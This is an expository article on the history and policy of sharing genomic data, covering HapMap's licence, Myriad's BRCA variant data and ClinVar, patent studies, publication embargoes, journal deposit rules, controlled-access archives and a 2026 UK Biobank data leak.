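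The International HapMap Consortium protected its individual genotypes with a free click-wrap licence, a contract that users accept by clicking a button on a website. Users promised not to prevent others from using the genotypes, and to share them only with people who had accepted the same terms. Free software developers use a similar contract, the copyleft licence, to stop companies from closing off shared code. The restriction applied only to the individual genotypes. The consortium put its laboratory test designs and figures on how common each variant was in public databases throughout, according to the Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004).

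The licence kept the HapMap genotypes out of the public databases, where most biologists would have looked for them, because those databases take only data without conditions. As a result, Ensembl, a widely used genome browser, could not show the genotypes next to genes. Francis Collins, the US project's leader, called this an unavoidable consequence in NHGRI's *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004). Users who had accepted the licence terms couldn't add the genotypes to the databases either, since that would have passed them to people who hadn't.

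On 10 December 2004 the consortium dropped the licence. By then it had released data on about a million SNPs, Perlegen Sciences, a California company, had published genotypes for about 1.6 million, and new software could derive haplotypes from genotypes. The consortium concluded that anyone in the field could now work out the haplotypes and tag SNPs, which made them obvious and so unpatentable. In its view, a large enough public release could therefore replace the licence. Dropping the licence also allowed Ensembl and the other public databases to take the data.

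HapMap's licence is a rare case of a restriction on genome data that ended once it was no longer needed. The Sanger Institute described it as a temporary tool, and when it ended depended on how much data was public, which the consortium could measure. GISAID, which also uses an access agreement, has kept its conditions in place.

Some officials thought patent restrictions could be too strict. *NIH data and resource sharing, data release and intellectual property policies* points out that many users of genome data work in companies, and that limiting their patents could discourage them from developing products. HapMap's terms let users patent something like a drug, as long as the patent did not stop others from using the genotypes.

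### Myriad and the BRCA genes

All three projects were designed to prevent patents. Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, showed how much a business could keep after its patents failed. Harmful variants of the genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad helped find the genes in the mid-1990s, patented them, and used the patents to stop other American laboratories from selling tests. Myriad's full test eventually cost more than $3,000.

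A laboratory that reads a patient's *BRCA* genes often finds a rare variant. To decide whether it is dangerous, the laboratory needs to know how often the variant appears in people with cancer and whether affected relatives also carry it. If nobody can classify the variant, the patient gets a result of "uncertain significance", which is little help in deciding whether to have her ovaries removed. The laboratory that has tested the most people can classify the most variants, and because of the patents, Myriad had tested nearly every patient in the United States.

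Myriad at first deposited its variants in the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database hosted by NIH. It stopped in the mid-2000s and treated its classifications as trade secrets. The company later reported uncertain results in about 3% of tests, while European laboratories reported about 20%. Myriad made this comparison itself and benefited from it, and the laboratories did not all classify variants in the same way, but Myriad had far more cases to learn from.

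In June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a naturally occurring piece of DNA is a product of nature and cannot be patented merely because it has been isolated. Competitors including Ambry Genetics, a Californian laboratory, announced *BRCA* tests within days. Australia's highest court reached a similar result, and ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether Congress should reverse the American rulings. The 2013 ruling did not affect privately held data, which companies can keep as trade secrets. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no expiry date and does not require public disclosure. ELSIhub notes that uncertainty over what is patentable can push inventors towards secrecy.

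### Recovering the data through ClinVar

In 2013 NCBI opened ClinVar, a free public archive where laboratories post their classifications of variants and the evidence for them. It also shows where laboratories disagree. Ambry, GeneDx, Invitae and other testing companies contributed. Cook-Deegan and McGuire named Myriad as the main example of a firm that was instead building its strategy on a private database.

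Clinics could share Myriad's variant classifications without the company's cooperation because Myriad had to send each result to the doctor who ordered the test, which left thousands of classifications in clinic files. The Sharing Clinical Reports Project asked cancer genetics clinics to put *BRCA* results that Myriad had reported since 2006 into ClinVar, according to The Forward's *Genetics Lab Refuses to Share Data That Could Save*. In October 2014, American laboratories lost their exemption from the rule that people can request their medical records, so patients could also request their data from Myriad. The company tried to limit such sharing by requiring users of its online portal to keep variant data secret.

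Myriad's main public argument concerned the quality of public databases. *Myriad study shows discrepancies in Clinvar database for hereditary cancer classification* (Ford, 2017) reports a study by the company and a Northwestern University researcher, which found that public databases classified *BRCA* variants inconsistently and could harm patients as a result. ClinVar keeps old and research-grade entries alongside those of current clinical laboratories, but others can see and correct its disagreements, which they can't do with a private file. The risk of keeping data private became clear when Myriad downgraded a *BRCA* variant from harmful to uncertain. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics responded by urging laboratories that did not share their data, and Myriad in particular, to put it in ClinVar (Becker's Hospital Review, *Medical society asks DNA testing companies to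 share findings in public database*).

In a position statement on data sharing, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2021), which had been the lead plaintiff against Myriad's patents, used *BRCA* as its example of shared data helping patients, because pooled evidence had settled the classification of many uncertain variants. Myriad then changed course, according to the headline of Altmetric's *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023*. BioUtah's *Myriad Genetics Issues 2022 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* lists sharing hereditary cancer data with ClinVar among the company's contributions to research.

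According to ClinVar's *Myriad Genetics, Inc*, Myriad had made 15,099 submissions by April 2024, but only 119 were for *BRCA1* and 185 for *BRCA2*. It had made 1,549 for *APC*, a gene linked to bowel cancer, and 909 for *PALB2*, another breast cancer gene. Its *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* counts had risen by late 2025 but were still small compared with those of its competitors. The table's figures come from ClinVar Miner's *Variants in gene BRCA1* and *Variants in gene BRCA2*, pages on a University of Utah site that tabulates ClinVar's contents. Several laboratories can submit the same variant, so the rows overlap.

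| Submitter | *BRCA1* variants | *BRCA2* variants |
|---|---|---|
| Labcorp Genetics (formerly Invitae) | 6,592 | 13,024 |
| Ambry Genetics | 4,914 | 10,369 |
| Sharing Clinical Reports Project | 770 | 1,462 |
| Myriad Genetics | 188 | 371 |
| All submitters | 13,415 | 19,967 |

The clinics had recovered about four times as many *BRCA* variants from Myriad's reports as Myriad itself had submitted. The company also left out most variants of uncertain significance, for which other laboratories' evidence would help most. They made up only four of its 559 *BRCA* entries, compared with about half of Labcorp's. Myriad has shared data much more freely on genes for which it never had a monopoly. One would expect this pattern from a company protecting an old advantage, although the counts can't establish its motive.

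In December 2023, Myriad Genetics announced a registry of test results from more than a million patients, which it called freely available for research (Myriad Genetics, 2023). Researchers must apply, however, and Myriad must approve their projects before they can begin. By contrast, anyone can download ClinVar's records without giving a name or a reason.

In October 2026 Myriad agreed to sell its prenatal testing business, but not its hereditary cancer tests, to Labcorp for $210 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Myriad Genetics to sell prenatal health testing business to Labcorp* (2026). The companies expect to complete the sale by early 2027. On 2 November Myriad, which had kept data from competitors, detected an intruder in its computer network and suspended testing for a time. secwatch.observer's *Myriad Genetics discloses Nov 2 network breach* (2026) reports that the company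 was still investigating whether the intruder had reached patient records.

Cook-Deegan and McGuire predicted that a private database would lose its value as public ones caught up, until it cost more to maintain than it was worth. ClinVar now holds far more *BRCA* variants than all public sources combined did in 2013, and Myriad has begun to contribute to it. Nobody outside Myriad can tell how much its private data still add. ClinVar also depends on voluntary contributions from a few firms, and its largest *BRCA* contributor, Invitae, went bankrupt in 2024 before Labcorp bought it.

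### Did private claims slow research?

Two studies by Heidi Williams, the second with Bhaven Sampat, measured what happened to genes under private control. They reached different answers.

Williams (2013) studied the 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced before the public project reached them. Celera's terms covered each gene until the public centres sequenced it too, which took at most two years. Williams compared these genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year, measuring how much scientists later learned about each gene's links to traits and diseases and whether anybody developed a diagnostic test for it. By 2009, Celera genes had about 1.2 publications each on average, compared with 2.1 for the public genes, and 3.0% of Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%.

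Part of that gap could have come from differences between the genes, since the public centres may have sequenced the most interesting ones first. Williams adjusted for such differences and also followed the same genes from year to year, before and after they became public. She estimated that Celera's terms reduced both research and product development by 20–30%. The Celera genes did not catch up once they were free to use, perhaps because scientists had already built their projects around other genes.

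Sampat and Williams (2019) matched the sequences in US patent applications to human genes and found that scientists had already been studying the patented genes more heavily before the patents existed. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would therefore make patents appear to help research. To avoid this bias, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in applications that the patent office had refused. They also used the fact that some examiners are stricter than others, so whether an applicant gets a patent depends partly on who reviews the file. They did not find an important average effect of patents on scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests with either method.

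The studies differ mainly in what they compare. Almost all of the patent applications in the second study became public whether or not the patent office granted them, so scientists could read the sequences and the study isolates the effect of the owner's right to exclude others. Celera, by contrast, restricted the data itself. Scientists had to accept a contract before they saw it and couldn't redistribute it freely.

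Scientists can also ignore a patent more easily than a database they can't access. In a 2005 survey of academic biomedical researchers by John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen, about 1% reported delaying a project because of somebody else's patent, and none reported abandoning a project for that reason. Few of them checked for patents.

Patents can still do serious harm in a few cases that an average does not show. Mildred Cho and colleagues (2003) surveyed directors of American clinical genetics laboratories, and a quarter said they had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence. This does not necessarily contradict Sampat and Williams, who recorded whether a gene had a test, not how many laboratories sold it. *BRCA* testing remained available while Myriad held its patents, but patients had only one supplier and could not get an independent second opinion.

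Neither study examined a hidden collection of patients' variants. Myriad's files are closer to Celera's database than to a patent, because outsiders cannot read them. They are harder to recreate than Celera's database, though. The public centres could resequence Celera's genes in two years, but a competitor that wants Myriad's evidence has to wait until enough people with the same rare variants take its own test.

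## Credit for data producers, publication embargoes and journal deposit rules

Early release lets academic rivals, as well as companies, use a laboratory's data before the laboratory publishes on it. Hiring committees and grant reviewers count papers rather than GenBank deposits, so a laboratory can lose much of the credit for a genome it sequenced if rivals publish on it first.

Richard Hyman, whose group had released the malaria parasite's sequence early in the hope of speeding up drug discovery, explained in *The Ethical Use of Unpublished DNA Sequences* why sequencers had this problem more than other scientists. Even raw sequence contains a lot of usable information, so hundreds of outside scientists used each genome project's unpublished data to design or interpret experiments. Most of them were no threat to the producers, but a few wanted to publish on the genome as a whole, and the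 conflict was with them.

### From a restriction to a code of manners

In December 2000 the US genome institute, NHGRI, told grantees who had begun to use the same whole-genome method as Celera to post the raw readings from their machines every week. A rule that applied only to assembled sequence would have left their data hidden until late in the project. In return, NHGRI let them attach a notice allowing any use of the data except publishing a complete assembly or another large-scale analysis before the producers did. According to NHGRI (2003), the notice attracted little attention until early 2002, when scientists began to argue about whether any such limit could apply to genomes in the public databases.

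The Wellcome Trust invited about 40 producers, users, database staff, journal editors and funders to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on 14 and 15 January 2003 to settle the argument. The meeting's report, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), covers "community resource projects", meaning those designed mainly to produce data or materials for other scientists. It divides the responsibility among three groups:

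- Funders should make unrestricted release a condition of their grants, pay for central databases, and give producers enough money to do the first analysis of their own data.
- Producers should release data immediately and publish a "Project Description" at the start, saying what they will produce and analyse, and when. This also gives users something to cite.
- Users should cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing a major paper on the data, if necessary by discussing their plans with them.

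The participants admitted that they could not guarantee producers the first paper, because any restriction strong enough to do so would defeat the purpose of early release. They relied on etiquette instead, and the following month NHGRI proposed releasing its sequence data without restrictions. The participants also extended the Bermuda Principles to raw sequence data and recommended early release for other kinds of large data set, such as protein structures.

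### The embargo gets an end date

NHGRI soon applied the Fort Lauderdale approach to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project to find the working parts of the human genome. The pilot phase covered about 1% of the genome. NHGRI's *ENCODE Project Data Release Policy (2003-2007)* promises that anyone may use the data without restriction, but also tells all investigators to get the producers' consent before using unpublished data in their own papers. Data counted as unpublished until they appeared in a journal, so a producer who was slow to publish could hold up other researchers' papers indefinitely. Producers did not have to collaborate with anyone who asked.

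In a later phase, ENCODE replaced this open-ended courtesy with a nine-month moratorium, after which anyone could publish. Users no longer had to ask, and producers knew how long they had before others could publish. Contreras argues in *Data Sharing, Latency Variables and Science Commons* that timing rules generally reduce negotiation costs.

NIH set a longer term in 2007 for genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA at hundreds of thousands of points to find variants linked to a disease. It first proposed giving researchers who submitted data nine months of exclusive publication, then extended this to 12 after they said nine was too short. Pablo Gejman, a psychiatrist at Northwestern University, still considered a year barely long enough, according to The Scientist's *NIH genetic database "a good start"*.

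In May 2009 Genome Canada and other funders held a meeting in Toronto that turned genomics practices for early data release into general advice. Participants wanted early release to cover other large reference collections, including data on proteins and on the small molecules in cells. They suggested that any period reserved for data producers to publish first should apply only to "global" analyses of a data set and ideally end within one year. Producers would announce their plans in a citable "marker paper". Other researchers could submit a paper at any time if their analysis did not overlap with those plans. If it did, they should talk to the producers, perhaps about publishing together. Laboratories testing a specific hypothesis could wait until publication to release their data.

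### One data set under four rules

Suppose a laboratory finishes generating a data set on 1 March 2010, needs three months to clean it, and publishes its paper on 1 September 2011. A rival group needs six months with the data to write a competing paper. The table compares the Bermuda rule, the 2007 NIH embargo, the 2014 NIH rule that replaced it, and traditional release at publication.

| Rule | Others can read the data | Others can publish on the data | Knowledge latency | Rights latency | Rival can submit a paper |
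|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | 2 March 2010 | 2 March 2010 | 1 day | None | 2 September 2010 |
| 12-month embargo | 1 June 2010 | 1 June 2011 | 3 months | 12 months | 1 June 2011 |
| Six-month hold | 1 December 2010 | 1 December 2010 | 9 months | None | 1 June 2011 |
| Release at publication | 1 September 2011 | 1 September 2011 | 18 months | None | 1 March 2012 |

The embargo and the hold delay this rival by the same amount. The rival can write its paper during the embargo and wait to publish, but under the hold it cannot start until December. A scientist who only wants to look something up gets the data six months sooner under the embargo. Only releasing the data at publication guarantees that the producers publish first.

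### Why embargoes were hard to enforce

An embargo works only if users know that it exists and when it ends. NIH could at least identify dbGaP users, because they had to apply for the data and accept terms. In September 2009 a team retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, soon after it appeared online, because it had used dbGaP data still under embargo.

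NIH abandoned the embargo in its 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy. It said users had found the dates hard to track, especially when one data set had several, and so risked breaking the rule by accident. Under the new policy, NIH generally releases human genomic data within six months of the start of submission, or when a journal accepts the first paper if that is sooner. Users can then publish immediately. Many commenters on the draft wanted 12 or 18 months before release, while others said that even a six-month delay departed from the Bermuda and Fort Lauderdale principles. NIH generally allows producers to wait until publication to release non-human data.

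The problem is worse in databases that allow anonymous download. The INSDC archives do not accept conditions on their records, so producers have to state their requests elsewhere, such as in a marker paper, and a user who downloads thousands of genomes at once is unlikely to see them. The line between a narrow question and a global analysis is also vague. A study of one gene family across a whole genome could be either, depending on who is asked. The Toronto participants left such cases to journal editors and reviewers, who were supposed to check the data's terms.

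Joly, Dove and colleagues (2012) note in *Open science and community norms* that genomics projects had been adding restrictions to what began as a simple principle of open sharing. They recommend also considering alternatives that are easier to run or demand less from open science.

### The case for abolishing them, and the producers' reply

In *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, published in *Science* in January 2019, Amann, Baichoo and colleagues, a group of fifty scientists, called for an end to restrictions on public genomic data. They argued that the Fort Lauderdale agreement contradicts itself, because producers are told to release data "without restriction" while users are told to recognise the producers' interest in publishing first. Some institutions had relied on the second statement to make restrictions official, and some lead scientists claimed control over further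 analysis even after publishing their own paper.

The fifty scientists also say that conditions have changed, because databases now combine hundreds of thousands of data sets and cannot track which of them have led to a paper. Outsiders may have better software than the producers, or compare thousands of data sets to answer a question the producers never asked. The scientists think data should be free to use once they are public under the funder's rules, except for sensitive human data. They want credit to come from citable identifiers for data sets, and from separate career tracks for people who generate data and people who analyse them, because one person should not be expected to do both.

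Producers answer that generating data takes years of project design, sampling and laboratory work, often by students and postdoctoral researchers who need a paper to get their next job. They also worry that outsiders will publish errors that the producers would have caught. The Molecular Ecologist's *Towards unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019) notes that most of the fifty were tenured, and losing a paper does less harm to a tenured scientist's career. Contreras argues more generally for compromise, telling Washington University in St. Louis that if the terms favour users too heavily, "these commons, or bodies of data, aren't going to be created".

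There is little evidence that papers by outsiders harm the data producers. The Toronto participants reported that outsiders had published many papers from early data, and that these had rarely affected the producers' own later papers. They based this on experience, however, and did not count cases. A count would also have missed laboratories that were too worried to release any data.

ENCODE is a better test of whether producers keep taking part without an embargo. It ended its moratorium in March 2014, when its *Updated data release policy* (2014) allowed anyone to publish on its data as soon as they were released, asking only for a citation. ENCODE's *Data Use, Software, and Analysis Release Policies* kept that rule for the 2016–2019 phase, which covered many more cell types, so dropping the embargo did not stop producers from taking part. But ENCODE's members had large grants to produce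 data for others. A doctoral student sequencing one species has no such protection, and Amann and colleagues accept that credit matters most when producers have fewer resources than the outsiders who use their data.

A publication embargo also does not address objections unrelated to papers. In *Rights, interests and expectations*, Hudson, Garrison and Sterling (2020) point to Indigenous communities' poor experiences with genetic research and argue that fair benefits depend on these communities participating more.

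Neither side has won completely. Pathoplexus, a newer database of virus sequences, lets submitters restrict the use of their data for up to a year. The supplement to the 2025 *Nature Reviews Genetics* comment *Genomic data sharing* reprints the two statements that Amann and colleagues consider contradictory, but omits Toronto's one-year limit.

### An accession number as the price of publication

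Journals can enforce a deposit rule before publication, when a scientist most wants something from them. The author has to give an accession number in the manuscript, and an editor can refuse to publish a paper without one. Checking for the number takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the science.

In the late 1980s, *Nucleic Acids Research* and other journals began to require authors to deposit their sequences in DNA databases themselves, because database staff could no longer keep up with the flow of published sequences. The rule applies regardless of who funded the research, so it also covers companies and scientists whose funders have no data policy.

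Journal deposit rules do not apply to data that nobody publishes on, and they permit any delay before publication. Editors can also waive them for a paper they badly want, as *Science* did in 2001 for Celera's human genome and *Nature* did in 2024 for the code of AlphaFold 3, an AI model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

### How the Protein Data Bank's rule held

The Protein Data Bank is the archive for the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York with seven structures. Most of its early entries came from crystallographers, who work out a structure by passing X-rays through a crystal of the protein. Other researchers need the coordinates, a list of each atom's position, to check the result or design a drug that fits the protein, which they can't do from a printed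 picture.

Deposits were voluntary at first, and many crystallographers published a picture of a structure but kept the coordinates, because a structure could take years to solve and they wanted to use it for further papers. In the late 1980s Frederic Richards of Yale and other crystallographers campaigned for a compulsory rule. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines that told authors to deposit their coordinates but let them keep them private for up to a year after publication, and the underlying X-ray measurements for up to four years. By the early 1990s most of the relevant journals required a Protein Data Bank number, and the NIH institute that funded much of the work had adopted the guidelines.

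The one-year hold let crystallographers publish a paper while withholding its data for up to a year. In 1998 Alexander Wlodawer and other crystallographers proposed in *Science* that journals end it. *Science* and *Nature* changed their rules that year to require release at publication, and NIH followed in 1999. Since 2008 depositors of crystal structures have also had to supply the X-ray measurements. The Protein Data Bank passed 200,000 structures in 2023, and its terms have become more open over five decades.

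The rule's design explains much of this success. There is one archive, and one accession number shows whether an author has complied. The leading journals adopted the same rule at about the same time, so authors could not avoid it by submitting elsewhere. Crystallographers themselves demanded the rule, and had reason to, because every depositor also used other people's structures. The rule also requires less than the Bermuda Principles did. Crystallographers can keep a structure private until their paper appears, so the archive has never needed to protect them from others publishing first. However, unpublished structures can stay private, including many that drug companies solve for their own use.

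### Audits of journal rules and authors' promises

Compliance is much worse where no one checks for an accession number. Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares? Who Doesn't?*, looked for the data behind 11,603 papers from 2000 to 2009 that measured the activity of many genes at once. The main public archives held data for 25% of them. The share rose from under 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009, by which time many journals had deposit policies.

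Many authors instead promise that their data are available "on reasonable request". Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, tested this promise on papers that BioMed Central published in January 2019. They requested data from 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share. Only 254 authors replied, and 122, or 6.8% of those asked, supplied the data. Some of those who did not reply may have changed jobs or missed the email.

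In the largest review, *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing in the medical and health sciences*, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) combined 105 studies covering more than 2.1 million articles. They estimated that 8% of papers published since 2016 declared their data public, but only 2% had actually made them so. Declarations had become more common over time, while actual sharing had not clearly increased. Compliance with journals' mandatory policies ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the journal and the type of data. Privacy partly explains the low rate of sharing, since doctors cannot freely post patients' records, but it does not explain why data declared public were unavailable.

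Stricter policies help, though not always enough. Amann and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which both required authors to share raw data. The researchers obtained the data for 17 of 37 trials (46%). In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines and colleagues (2013) compared journals with different policies, using 229 papers that all relied on the same genetics software. Recommending that authors archive their data made little difference, but requiring it and making authors state in the paper where the data were worked far better.

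A valid accession number does not guarantee that a reader can open the file. For human genomes, it often leads to a controlled-access archive such as dbGaP. Powell reports that repositories around the world now hold the genetic data of tens of millions of people, and that researchers still struggle to use data from published studies.

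## Controlled access to the genomes and health records of research participants

Archives control access to human data because a genome identifies the person it came from, and the health record stored with it may contain a diagnosis. The Human Genome Project could publish its sequence because the DNA came from a few anonymous donors and had no medical information attached. But finding the genes behind common diseases requires DNA and health records from thousands of living people.

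When NIH opened dbGaP in 2006, it restricted access only to the records of individuals. Anybody could download pooled results, such as how common each variant was among patients and among healthy volunteers. NIH considered pooled results safe because they described groups, but it changed that view within two years.

### How pooled results can reveal who took part

Homer and colleagues (2008, *PLoS Genetics*) looked for a way for forensic scientists to tell whether a suspect's DNA was present in a sample that mixed many people's DNA. They could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of the total. The test also works on a study's table of allele frequencies, which shows how common each DNA letter is at each SNP in a group, because the table describes the same kind of mixture in numbers.

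Suppose the letter A makes up 30% of all copies of one SNP in the general population. A woman carries A on both of her copies, so her own frequency is 100%. If she is one of 1,000 patients in a study, she raises the expected frequency among the patients by 0.07 percentage points, the 70-point difference divided by 1,000. Chance moves the frequency in a group of that size by about one point, so a single SNP provides almost no evidence of whether she is in the study.

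The test adds up such tiny shifts across the genome. At each SNP, the analyst checks whether the woman's frequency is closer to the patients' or to the general population's. If she was not in the study, chance moves the patients' frequencies towards hers about as often as away, and the differences cancel out. If she was, the patients' frequencies are slightly closer to hers on average. In a simplified version of the test, with N people in the group and *s* SNPs that vary independently, these shifts add up to an amount proportional to *s*/N, while the random noise grows only to √(*s*/N). The signal is therefore √(*s*/N) times as large as the noise. With 1,000 patients, this ratio is about 0.3 for 100 SNPs, which makes the test useless, but about 7 for 50,000 SNPs, far more than chance would produce.

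Anyone running the test must already have the woman's genotype, perhaps from a consumer DNA test. They also need comparison figures from people of similar ancestry, because a poor match can make an outsider look like a participant. The test shows only that she took part, but if the group consists of people with schizophrenia, that reveals her diagnosis.

NIH removed pooled results from the open part of dbGaP in August 2008, and the Wellcome Trust did the same for its large disease studies. For the next ten years, a scientist who wanted to know how common a variant was among the patients in an NIH study usually had to apply for access. In November 2018 NIH made most of these results public again because it judged that their value to research outweighed a small risk to privacy. It kept access controlled for studies that the submitting institution marked as sensitive, for example because they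 covered an isolated population or a stigmatised condition.

NIH did not reopen the records of individuals, which are easier to trace. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had identified close to 50 people from genomes that research projects had put online. The Y chromosome passes from father to son, as surnames usually do, and genealogy websites list Y-chromosome markers next to surnames. The team used these sites to guess a few men's surnames, narrowed the search by each man's age and state, and used family trees to name his relatives. NIH responded by moving the participants' ages out of public view, but the genomes were already public.

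### The gate, step by step

UK Biobank, a British charity, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and holds their genomes, blood measurements, questionnaires and health records. Its staff have described its approach as open access, for example in *The advantages of UK Biobank's open access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues, 2019), but nobody can use the data on individuals without approval. A June 2026 report by its Oversight Committee describes each stage of access (UK Biobank, 2026). NIH's archives work in much the same way.

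1. Consent. Volunteers agreed that UK Biobank could follow their health records and that researchers anywhere, in universities or companies, could use the data for health research in the public interest. Consent for a study in dbGaP may be narrower. If patients agreed only to diabetes research, the archive attaches that limit to their data.
2. De-identification. Staff replace names and health service numbers with codes, blur the faces in brain scans, and withhold details such as rare occupations. They normally give a home's location only to the nearest square kilometre, or to 10 kilometres where few people live.
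3. Application. An institution must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank also checks each researcher. The applicant describes the project and chooses the level of data it needs.
4. Review. A committee of UK Biobank's board decides, with advice from ethicists at the University of Oxford. In the case of NIH's own controlled-access archives, federal employees must review and authorise each request, according to NIH (2025) in its security standards for them.
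5. Agreement. The institution signs a contract called a Material Transfer Agreement, whose terms it cannot negotiate. It promises not to sell or pass on the data, to publish its findings, to return its results to UK Biobank, and to delete the data when the project ends, usually after three years.
6. Use. Researchers either download the data to their own computers or analyse them on a platform that the archive controls.

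UK Biobank could itself check an applicant's credentials and read the proposal. Once an institution had downloaded the data, UK Biobank depended mainly on that institution's annual declaration that it was keeping to the agreement. Staff also compared published papers with the approved project and asked about authors who weren't registered on it.

UK Biobank tells researchers to suppress very small numbers when they publish results, and to include at least 100 people in each group shown on a website of summary results. These rules stop readers from picking out individuals in small counts. They do much less against the membership test, since 50,000 independent SNPs from a group of 100 would give a signal about 22 times as large as the noise. UK Biobank responds that anyone trying to recognise a genome must first have a comparable one linked to a name.

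### Six countries lose access

NIH set up controlled access to protect participants, and in 2025 it began using it for national security as well. In February 2024, President Biden's Executive Order 14117 directed the Justice Department to keep bulk data on Americans, including genomes, away from "countries of concern". NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 2 April, applied the resulting rules to the agency's own archives. From 4 April, NIH barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from all its controlled-access data, regardless of their projects or how well they had kept earlier agreements.

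The case for the bar is that NIH relies on a user's promise once data are downloaded, and a government with power over the user may be able to force the user to break it, however trustworthy the scientist. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The executive order warned that hostile governments could use artificial intelligence to analyse bulk personal data for espionage or blackmail. A genome also identifies a person permanently, since it can't be replaced like a stolen password, and it can help identify relatives who never joined a study.

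Congress also put pressure on NIH. A 2023 law required the agency to consider national security in its genomic data policies, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that NIH monitor users' compliance proactively.

The bar hinders legitimate research. A cancer group in Shanghai that relied on dbGaP would have had two days' notice. Geneticists need data from many populations, because a variant that is rare in Europe may be common in East Asia. China already restricts exports of human genetic data, and an American bar gives it another reason not to share. Participants gave their DNA for research on disease, and many of their consent forms did not limit which countries' researchers could use it. A bar on new access also does little about copies that institutions in the six countries already held, because NIH cannot inspect their computers.

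NIH announced the ban without citing a case in which a foreign government had misused data from its archives. Any such case might well be secret, but outsiders can't weigh the ban's benefit against the lost research without knowing of one. Judged by who may use the data, the ban clearly eroded the commitment to sharing, because scientists in the six countries who had qualified under the 2014 policy no longer did.

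In December 2025 NIH published a draft policy in the *Federal Register* that would control access to more kinds of data (NIH, 2025). It lists eleven types that NIH-funded researchers would have to protect, including genomes, personal health data, scans of the head, and large-scale measurements of proteins or gene activity. Scientists have long posted human gene-activity data in open archives, often because journals required it. Under the draft they could still do so if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. Archives that only register users would not count as controlled, and controlled archives would have to restrict sharing with the six countries.

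NIH's draft would not require anyone to withdraw data already shared. The Genomic Data Sharing Policy would apply to any study with human genomic data from 100 or more people, and would no longer cover non-human data. NIH suggested it might list summary results among the data that researchers typically don't need to control, which would preserve the 2018 reversal. NIH accepted comments on the draft until 18 March 2026. It had already restricted the sharing of generative AI models trained on controlled-access data.

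### UK Biobank's records on a Chinese sales site

In 2019 UK Biobank held a meeting in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to use its data, and the head of Britain's Medical Research Council attended. According to UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, more than 30,000 researchers from over 90 countries had registered with UK Biobank and had produced over 9,000 papers.

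On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff checked more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three seemed to offer individual records, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 participants. The technology minister, Ian Murray, told the House of Commons that the data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026).

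UK Biobank could compare samples from the sellers with its records of what it had given each project. It traced one listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate had used a registered colleague's login, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had done the same. It has not fully explained the third listing, in which a screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital but the dataset on offer matched a different project at a hospital in Shanghai. These accounts come largely from the institutions, and the committee said it had little opportunity to verify them.

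The logins gave access to the platform, but the platform should have stopped anyone from taking the records out. It did not, because UK Biobank was changing its original model in stages and had not finished.

| Period | Where researchers worked | What they could take away |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021 | Their own computers | All the data approved for the project |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Their own computers, or the platform for whole genomes | Everything except whole genomes |
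| August 2024 to April 2026 | The platform, with some exemptions | Files they had made themselves, which nobody checked |
| From 23 April 2026 | Platform closed | Nothing |
| First stage of reopening | The platform | Nothing |
| Later stages | The platform | Results that pass a check, first by staff and then by software |

UK Biobank's platform began as a way to handle whole genomes, which were too large to download. In August 2024 UK Biobank extended its block on downloads to the rest of its data. Researchers still needed to export their results to publish them, so the block covered only files UK Biobank had supplied. If somebody altered a table of participants and saved it as a new file, the platform treated it as a result. UK Biobank believes all three leaks happened this way.

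Some users had warned of this weakness a year earlier. medConfidential (2025), a British campaign group for medical privacy, quoted a letter in which they wrote that "a nefarious user could trivially export data" from the platform and that UK Biobank's access team had confirmed this. In March 2026, the group complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank seemed not to check outputs and that nobody independent had assessed the platform.

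UK Biobank had already agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that family doctors' records would not go on the platform without a checking system, but it left half a million people's existing data without one. It began to look for a supplier for the system in February 2026. That month the government approved researchers' access to the family doctors' records, which should double the number of recorded cases of conditions that family doctors commonly treat, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026).

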